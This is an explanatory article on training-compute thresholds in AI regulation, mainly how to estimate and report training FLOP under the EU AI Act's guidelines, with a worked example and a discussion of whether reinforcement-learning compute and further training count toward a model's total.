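# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and developer safety frameworks when pretraining stalls

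## Compute triggers and the shift away from larger pretraining runs

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training computation above which a law or company policy places extra duties on an AI model's developer. The European Union and California have thresholds in their rules for general-purpose models, and the United States federal government had one for a little over a year. Several developers include related triggers in their own safety policies. Lawmakers designed the first thresholds in 2023 and 2024, when the surest way to make a model more capable was to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers have since made much of their progress in other ways, so it is no longer obvious that a count of training operations identifies the models the drafters had in mind.

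### What the numbers count

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. A threshold refers to the total over a whole training run, not the speed of the machines. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled and operations per second to the car's speed.

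Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or about 4,000 chips for three months, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 40,000 chips for the same period. Real runs need more chip time because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

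*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides a model's life into pretraining, post-training and deployment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the same model afterwards, including reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts, a scoring process grades them, and the training pushes the model towards the attempts that scored well. In deployment, people use the finished model, and the computation spent on running it is called inference compute. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to a piece by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, and policy staff from Google DeepMind. It therefore hardly mattered whether a rule counted pretraining alone or all training compute.

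Scaling laws link training compute to a model's abilities. Researchers found by experiment that a model's loss, the size of its errors when it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as a developer adds compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the right proportions. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute therefore predicts loss well but is a much rougher guide to any particular skill.

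### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model is in use needs a measure that is available before the model exists, and training compute comes close to providing one. As Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can calculate it in advance from the model's design and the quantity of data, and has good reason to do so carefully because a large run requires thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. The company that rents out the chips can also check the figure, since it can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the model, the data or the code.

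Compute also tracks cost. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, which they called optimistic, the chips alone cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for a run of 10^26. Thresholds that high exclude university groups and most small firms. Compute also tracks capability, through the scaling laws, and is harder to game than a benchmark, on which a developer can tune a model to do well or badly. If a developer cuts training compute and changes nothing else, the model gets worse and presumably less dangerous. This argument depends on nothing else changing, and much of the later trouble with thresholds comes from developers who changed many other things.

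Heim and Koessler proposed the compute threshold as an initial filter, not a measure of danger. Crossing it should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can absorb an attack, so a threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some harmful ones. Heim and Koessler compare their proposal to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create, without treating the user count as a finding of harm.

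The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The US executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. California's 2025 transparency law also uses 10^26, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also meet a revenue test.

The American order, Executive Order 14110, was the first of these to take effect. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023. It required companies to tell the government about any current or planned training run above 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, and to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked it on taking office in January 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February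 2025. So no model known to have crossed the threshold was released while the order was in force, although companies may well have had to report some training runs in progress.

Heim and Koessler wrote in August 2024 that compute would become a worse proxy if scaling laws ceased to hold or if pretraining came to matter less to a model's final capabilities. They expected any such change to be gradual. They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning then typically added about 1 percent to the total. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model whose gains came from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning before each answer.

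### Growth in run size

People who say that pretraining has stalled may mean that developers have stopped making their runs much bigger, or that bigger runs bring smaller improvements. Either can be true without the other, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in all. Each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT models used around 100 times the compute of the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025).

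Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. The exact amounts are uncertain, but Epoch was fairly confident of the direction. Its explanation is mostly that new reasoning methods let OpenAI reach similar performance for less money. For example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, the new methods could reach about the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. These figures are illustrative, and Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it lacked the data and the months needed for experiments, and Anthropic's models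 were already ahead of its own at coding.

Epoch counts only the final training run here. It estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A company can shrink the training run that counts toward a threshold while spending far more on research on how to do that run well.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 appeared, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas five-fold annual growth would have given a factor of more than 50. The five-fold trend describes the largest training runs, which did keep growing but often did not produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used far more compute than GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its rivals. The trend therefore does not by itself show that a compute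 threshold still tracks the most capable models.

A shortage of chips explains part of the pause. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI) at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 training run would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more. The run would last for months, and OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

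More recent evidence on the size of training runs is thin. A summary that Epoch AI still displayed in July 2026 lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept rising five-fold a year, it would have been near 2.5 × 10^27 by then. Either growth stopped for a year, or developers surpassed Grok 4 without publishing enough for anyone to estimate by how much. The five-fold average is consistent with both explanations, since one flat year barely changes a trend fitted over six. According to reports that Ord cites, xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, which would put Grok 4's pretraining run at about half the total. Ord wrote in October 2025 that pretraining compute seemed to be growing more slowly than in 2020–2024, but that nobody could yet say how much more slowly.

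### Gains from each larger run

The argument that larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains began with press reports in November 2024 that leading laboratories had built models well beyond GPT-4's scale and seen only modest improvement in practical use. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them. You believes that OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and considered this a disaster. Reviewers likewise did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its size. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has another explanation for Grok 4's results. He thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result without the improved methods its competitors had developed.

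A calculation in tmychow's personal blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* counts against this. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Methods can't have changed much in so short a time, so the differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. The blogger drew a line through their benchmark scores and extended it to predict how a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute would score. GPT-4.5's scores were on the line or somewhat above it.

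That evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because the line comes from one company's models and the test case from another's. Training methods also improved in the almost two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. On that estimate, they gave GPT-4.5 the equivalent of nearly another sixfold increase in compute, so it should have finished clearly above a line that holds methods fixed.

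Still, a model can be on trend and disappointing. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute yields an improvement of similar size, so each improvement costs ten times as much as the one before. A $2 million step was good value, but a $200 million step has to be weighed against other uses of the money, and from late 2024 RL offered comparable improvement for a small fraction of the price. The evidence fits a fall in the relative value of pretraining better than a breakdown of the scaling laws. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, took much the same view, expecting pretraining to wait until the easy gains in reasoning were gone.

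A shortage of data could limit pretraining even when developers can afford larger runs. A larger model needs more text to train on, and the scaling laws hold only if the two grow together. Researchers cited in the same law journal article project that language models will have used the entire stock of public human-written text at some point between 2026 and 2032, if datasets keep growing at their recent pace. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and expects that amount to grow by half by 2030. Much of the web is poor training material, however, and Ord names a shortage of high-quality data as a possible reason for the modest gains beyond GPT-4. Developers can turn to private archives, images and video, or synthetic data (text generated by another model). If those substitutes prove poor, a developer has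 to either keep runs at their present size or accept smaller gains from bigger ones, so a data shortage could produce either kind of stall.

### The position in late 2026

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the pause would be short. By one estimate, developers had been scaling up reasoning training roughly tenfold every four months, which was cheap because they started from a small base. Once post-training cost about as much as pretraining, it could no longer grow faster than the whole budget, and larger runs would become attractive again. Epoch thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but You was more cautious about pretraining in particular and did not expect a new 10^27 FLOP pretraining run before 2027.

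The hardware for larger pretraining runs now exists. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated for Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month in December 2025, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Total capacity is only an upper limit on pretraining, since the same chips also serve customers and run experiments.

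GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is the best public sign that large runs are back. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Brockman called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of 400,000 for the next one, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run at 90 to 120 days and its cost at between $500 million and $1 billion. That cost is the number of chips multiplied by the number of days and an assumed rental price, so it isn't independent evidence of the run's size.

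These figures give a rough lower bound on Astra's training compute. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Astra had four times as many chips for at least as long. Nvidia's H100, the generation after the A100, is about three times as fast, and Astra ran on a newer generation still. If OpenAI kept the chips about equally busy in both cases, Astra took at least twelve times GPT-4's compute. Epoch's comparisons imply about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which puts Astra above 2 × 10^26, level with GPT-4.5, even without counting the newer chips' speed advantage over the H100. OpenAI's total training compute has therefore very probably started to grow again. It is unclear whether its pretraining compute has too, because neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has said how the run was divided between pretraining and RL, and either could take up a large share of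 three months on 100,000 GPUs.

No FLOP estimate appears to be public for Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard repeats the five-fold trend but gives no figure for any model from this year. A return to larger pretraining runs is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Epoch once extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed a 10^26 FLOP threshold by the start of 2027, but without published figures, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the real number is near 30 or far below it.

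## Counting a model's training compute under the EU AI Act

A developer that offers a large model in the European Union has to work out the model's training compute, which outsiders can usually only estimate for recent models. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Nearly all the detail on how to count this compute is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rather than in the Act itself.

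The Commission approved the guidelines on 18 July 2025 but could not formally adopt them until they were translated into every EU language, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission adopted them in November, according to BioDiritto's *EU* (2025), a summary from the University of Trento. The summary gives the same thresholds, estimation methods and approximate formula as the July text, and mentions no change to the counting rules. But it does not go through the annex item by item, so a company whose total is close to the limit should check the July wording against the official version.

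The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that counts compute differently should expect to defend its method.

### From the first estimate to the notification

The Commission expects the provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name) to estimate the model's cumulative training compute before it begins the large pretraining run. The estimate has to cover later training, including any planned RL. Recital 112, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, gives the reason for estimating in advance: training takes considerable planning, and companies set aside computing resources beforehand, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

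If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. A company that plans to train a model above the threshold can therefore be required to notify the Commission before training begins. In less clear cases, the Commission considers whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold.

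In the notification, the provider must give its compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers file the notification through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents. A provider can argue in the same filing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

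A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 has nothing to file yet, but it must closely track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a second round of RL six months after launch adds to the same total.

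This is slightly in tension with recital 111, which describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that the count ends at release. But the Commission would then have no reason to ask for monitoring throughout the lifecycle, and each improved version has its own deployment, so it is safer to keep counting after release.

Companies have more to monitor as training shifts towards RL. When pretraining took up nearly all training compute, a company that planned a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP could be fairly sure of staying below the threshold. If RL can use as much compute as pretraining, the same company might cross the threshold long after pretraining has ended, because it chose a larger RL run after seeing early results. Its two weeks would then run from the day it knew that the larger run would take the model over the threshold.

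### The duties above 10^25

Article 55 sets out what a provider of a model with systemic risk has to do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* groups the duties under four headings:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
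- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that implements these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Serious incidents for this purpose include theft of a model's weights and cases in which the model copies its own weights out. The duties also apply to open-weight models. A company that releases a smaller model under a free licence can be exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

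Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures, or by other adequate means. The extent of their obligations while a model is still in training is less clear. The Commission classifies a model from the moment it meets the condition, which may be well before release. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with the earlier consultation draft and finds no significant explanation of how the obligations work during development, although the AI Office had promised one.

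### The separate criterion of 10^23

The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply. It expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more compute than that and it can generate language (as text or speech), or produce images or video from text. The provider of such a model has lighter duties than those in Article 55. It must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

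The 10^23 FLOP figure is an indicator, not a fixed rule. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, because it cannot do a wide range of tasks, while an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose with less than 10^23. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because the examples that had lowered it were models that universities and non-profit bodies had trained purely for research.

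A developer can also have two correct compute figures for the same model, because the two thresholds use different counts. For the 10^23 criterion, it counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, the calculations through which training changes the model. To determine whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts cumulative compute, which includes more.

### What to include

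Under Recital 111, cumulative compute covers the activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission decided against an exhaustive list because methods change too quickly. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributes to parameter updates.

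A developer that trains a model on synthetic data the public cannot access must count the compute used to generate that data, including any data it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10.

Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if anyone can access the data. The Commission's reason is that a developer may be unable to distinguish such data from the rest of the public web. That makes sense for machine-written text that a company collects by accident, but much less for data the company generated itself. Even so, the exemption contains no exception for a developer that generates a dataset, publishes it and then excludes the compute used to generate it.

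Developers also count the compute used to train any existing weights they build into a model, such as when they merge two models by averaging their weights or start a new model from the weights of an old one.

The remaining exclusions cover:

- evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose the model and do not improve it;
- research whose only contribution is what people learned from it, such as experiments that led to a better training method, or failed attempts at synthetic data whose results the developer discarded;
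- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts in RL and the value functions that predict how well an attempt will turn out;
- the training of a parent model in distillation;
- recomputation of activations, a technique that saves memory by calculating intermediate results a second time instead of storing them.

The exclusion for research is large in practice, given how much companies such as OpenAI spend on experiments.

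When a developer distills a parent model into a smaller one, the smaller model's total excludes the compute that trained the parent, even if the parent is an earlier version of the same model. But if the parent generates private training text for the smaller model, that text is synthetic data, and the compute used to generate it counts. Suppose a parent that uses 400 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) generates 5 trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter, this takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer adds that to the smaller model's total but leaves out the parent's own training compute, which might be ten times as large.

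The July annex explicitly excludes the parent model's training compute from a distilled model's total, but a reader who relies on summaries could easily get this wrong. BioDiritto lists distillation among the later developments that generally belong to the same model's lifecycle when the same provider carries them out, which might suggest that the smaller model inherits the parent's compute. Orrick mentions the instructions on synthetic data and model merging, but not those on distillation. The exclusion does not settle whether a distilled model is a new model. If the Commission regarded it as a later stage of a parent that already poses systemic risk, the smaller model's own total would hardly matter.

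### Calculating the figure

A provider can use any method that is accurate enough. The Commission describes two, one that starts from the chips and another that starts from the model.

The hardware-based method calculates training compute as C = N·L·H·U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak it achieved. The annex's example is an unnamed image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 50 percent utilisation, the result is about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

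U, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is the hardest of these to get right. A monitoring tool may show that a chip was busy 95 percent of the time, but a busy chip can still run far below its peak speed because it is waiting for data from memory. Generating text usually achieves a lower share than training does, so a provider that uses one average for both will misjudge its RL compute. Recomputing every intermediate result also adds about a third to the work that training needs, and a developer should subtract this extra work if its measurements include it.

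The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips run faster with less precise numbers, so a provider that trains this way has to calculate its compute using the chip's peak speed at that precision.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes that data makes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For some large language models, the annex simplifies this to C ≈ 6·P·D, where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four operations.

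D, the number of training tokens, includes a token each time it is repeated. One model in the annex was trained for 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion training tokens. With 2.6 billion parameters, its training compute was about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the lower criterion even though the model is small.

The short formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups and send each token through only a few groups. The July annex defines P as the total number of parameters and recommends the formula only for some dense models, without giving an adjusted version for other models. The longer method implies that P should be the number of parameters active for each token, because parameters that a token never passes through perform no operations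 on it. The AI Office had described P this way in a footnote to its April consultation, as the number of parameters "active in each forward pass". For example, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 25 trillion tokens. A provider that used all 400 billion in the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and notify the Commission about a model that was below the threshold.

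The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. To account for this, the annex restricts the formula to models whose parameter count is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in their context. As written, this restriction excludes almost no models, because one twelfth of even a million-token context is only about 83,000, and current language models have billions of parameters. Providers that train on very long texts would do better to count the operations in each pass directly.

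Whichever method it chooses, the provider's estimate must be, in its best judgement, within 30 percent of the true figure. The Commission measures this margin against the reported estimate, so if a provider reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 10.4 × 10^24. With any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could therefore exceed the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers compare the estimate itself with 10^25 and do not have to add the margin first. Still, a provider in that range would be unwise to assume it has nothing more to do, since it must also document its assumptions and keep monitoring.

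### A worked count

A hypothetical developer plans to train the mixture-of-experts model described above, which has 40 billion active parameters. It will pretrain the model on 25 trillion tokens. In RL, the model will generate 40 trillion tokens of attempts at maths and programming problems, which automatic checks will grade. The developer will then train the model on the 4 trillion tokens it judges most useful. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2P operations, while training on one takes 6P.

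| Stage | Tokens | Operations per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 25 trillion | 6P | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating RL attempts | 40 trillion | 2P | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Training on selected attempts | 4 trillion | 6P | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| Total with all generation | | | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Total with parameter updates only | | | 6.96 × 10^24 |

If all the generation counts, the model is just over the threshold, and the developer has to notify the Commission before pretraining starts. If only parameter updates count, the model is about 30 percent below the threshold, and the developer only has to keep monitoring. Adding a 30 percent error margin to the lower figure, 6.96 × 10^24, gives about 9 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. The lower figure is also the one to compare with the 10^23 criterion, which it exceeds about seventyfold.

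Most of the difference comes from attempts that the developer discarded. If it counted only the compute used to generate the 4 trillion tokens it kept, the total would be 7.28 × 10^24. Generating the 36 trillion discarded tokens adds 2.88 × 10^24, which puts the model over the threshold. Rounded to two significant figures for the notification, the total is 1.0 × 10^25, so the model appears to be exactly on the threshold. The developer should explain in its description of the method that the unrounded figure is higher.

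The developer can check the pretraining figure with the hardware formula. Suppose it plans to use 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 35 days, at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. That gives 5.98 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly what the architecture formula gives. If the chips reach only 40 percent of their peak speed, the run will take about 44 days, but the amount of computation will not change.

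### Whether RL attempts count

The annex does not mention the attempts a model generates during RL. The compute used to generate them counts only if they qualify as synthetic data or if it falls under the general rule about compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

There is a strong case on both grounds for counting the attempts in RL. They are model-generated text that the developer trains on and the public normally cannot see. The Commission's example of generating 100 samples and selecting 10 closely resembles RL, where a developer may generate many answers to a problem and train the model on some of them. The general rule also supports counting the attempts, because without them the model would have nothing to learn from.

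The annex counts compute by default, and RL attempts are not on its list of things that providers may leave out, which is a reason to include them. A developer could reply that synthetic data means a dataset prepared before training, such as a set of machine-written textbooks, and that RL attempts are a temporary by-product of training. It could add that the Commission clearly had RL in mind when it wrote the annex, since the list includes reward models and value functions, which are RL tools, and could have named the attempts if it wanted them included. But the list covers only what providers may leave out, so the Commission did not need to name the attempts there to include them.

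The exclusion for failed experiments also does little to help such a developer. It covers work that improves a model only through what people learn from that work. An RL run that researchers abandoned, keeping only their notes, would probably be excluded. But the compute used to generate wrong answers during a successful run would still count, because the training process itself uses those answers or rejects them in favour of better ones.

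So the invented developer should report 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The correct figure would be less certain if it used a reward model instead of automatic checks. The annex excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't mention the compute used to run it. A reward model with 4 billion parameters that read all 40 trillion tokens would add 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and one as large as the main model would add 3.2 × 10^24. Under the general rule this compute should count too, since the scores determine what the model learns. A developer that wants to keep its total down has an incentive to argue otherwise, and the Commission could settle the question by stating explicitly how to count attempts and their scoring.

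### The Joint Research Centre study

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, and it represents their views, not the Commission's. Unlike Heim's 2024 paper with Koessler, it deals specifically with the EU's rule.

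The experts recommend that providers count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. The Commission also includes compute by default, but starts from a wider category, since compute can contribute to a model's capabilities without directly updating its parameters. On a strict reading of the experts' wording, the invented model would stay at 6.96 × 10^24, unless generating an attempt counts as a direct contribution to the update that follows.

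Erben and colleagues anticipated this kind of difficulty. They warn that the term "cumulative compute" needs clarification, and that newer methods make it harder to separate training a model from running it. One example is self-play, in which a system improves by practising against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games. Much of the compute in self-play goes to generating games or answers, so counting only parameter updates would miss a large part of it. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data partly closes that gap, though it does not mention RL.

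The experts would have providers notify when they commit resources to pretraining. This is close to the Commission's approach and has the advantage that a company can document the date. They thought regulators still needed to clarify what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will cross the threshold. Under the Commission's wording, crossing should be reasonably likely and the provider should be able to foresee it, which leaves room for disagreement about RL plans that depend on early results.

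The experts had little public data on which to base their advice. Of the companies that had released reasoning models when they wrote, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. For the rest, the experts relied on general lessons from limited data and informal conversations with employees. They added that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. That is a good reason to keep detailed counting rules in guidelines, which the Commission can revise more easily than the Act.

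### Checking a declared figure

A regulator needs to know whether a provider's declared figure is right and whether the provider has left any training undeclared. Erben and colleagues suggest checking a declared figure by comparing the results of the hardware and architecture methods. They also discuss whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters, which could help reveal undeclared runs.

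In the invented case, the comparison would work well for pretraining, since the parameter and token counts give 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP and 4,000 chips running for 35 days give nearly the same figure. If the developer had declared 3 × 10^24, the chip records would show about twice as much capacity as a run of that size needs. The AI Office could then ask the developer to explain the gap, but the gap would not prove the declaration false, because the chips might have performed badly or the developer might have restarted the run after a fault.

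RL compute is harder to check. The deciding part of the total in the invented example is the 36 trillion tokens that the developer discarded, which can't be inferred from the size of the finished model or its training set. Chip records would show that the machines were busy, but not whether they were doing RL or running evaluations and experiments, which do not count. An inspector would need the developer's logs of how much text the model generated and for what purpose. A provider that expects to finish near the threshold should keep these logs from the start, because it will also need them to support its own estimate.

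Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that fails to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk without waiting for a notification.

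The obligations themselves have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that had already trained a model with systemic risk for later release, or were still training one, had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission planned to start cooperatively, with informal contact during training and particular consideration for companies that had not released a model with systemic risk before. By late 2026 it did not appear to have announced any fine or other enforcement measure over a compute count. Providers therefore have to rely on the wording of the annex, with no decided case on whether discarded RL attempts count toward the total.

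## Deciding when further training makes a new regulated model

A developer that knows how to count compute still has to decide which training belongs to which model. If a company pretrains one base model, puts it through three rounds of RL, and releases the result of each round under a new name, a regulator could count one model or three. This question seldom arose when most major releases began with their own pretraining run, but it arises more often now that a company can improve a model more cheaply by training an existing base further.

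The coding company Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, both started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor reports that Composer 2 scored 52.2 percent on the harder tasks in Cursor's own benchmark and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent. Cursor also trains Composer on feedback from live use and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. Requiring separate paperwork for each of these checkpoints would be unreasonable, but the gain between the two named versions is large enough to matter.

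EU guidelines treat further training differently depending on who does it.

### Further training by the original developer

Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, a model remains the same model no matter how the original company or its contractor changes it after the large pretraining run starts. Smaller experimental runs beforehand do not start the lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to distinguish one model from the next. The rule sets no upper limit on later training compute, so a company could use ten times as much compute for RL as for pretraining and still have the same model.

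Suppose a company already sells a chat model in the EU and uses RL to turn it into a reasoning model. Its existing duties continue:

- it updates the model's technical documentation;
- it applies its copyright policy to the new training data;
- it updates the public summary of training content where the Commission's template requires this;
- it adds the new compute to the model's total;
- if the model poses systemic risk, it keeps assessing and reducing the risks, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

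The release of the reasoning version is presumably a key decision, although the Commission gives no examples.

The company does not have to start a new set of documents. If it has already notified the Commission that the model is above 10^25 FLOP, it does not have to notify again for the reasoning version. But a company that had persuaded the Commission to exempt a model above the threshold must notify again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. A big improvement in reasoning could easily count, because the exemption may rest on the model being weaker than the most advanced ones.

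The lifecycle rule also affects deadlines, because the August 2027 deadline for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 covers their whole lifecycle. A company could release a much stronger reasoning model in late 2026, built on a base it first sold in early 2025, and keep the later deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the company for publishing only a very brief description of its training data. The criticism is sound if GPT-5 was a new model, but OpenAI had until August 2027 to comply if GPT-5 was further training of a base already on the market.

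OpenAI has since declared several releases to be separate models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model, and applies the same disclosures to all later releases in its lifecycle. The company's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra use the same wording. If OpenAI follows the Commission's definition, each of the three models began with its own large pretraining run, but outsiders cannot check this.

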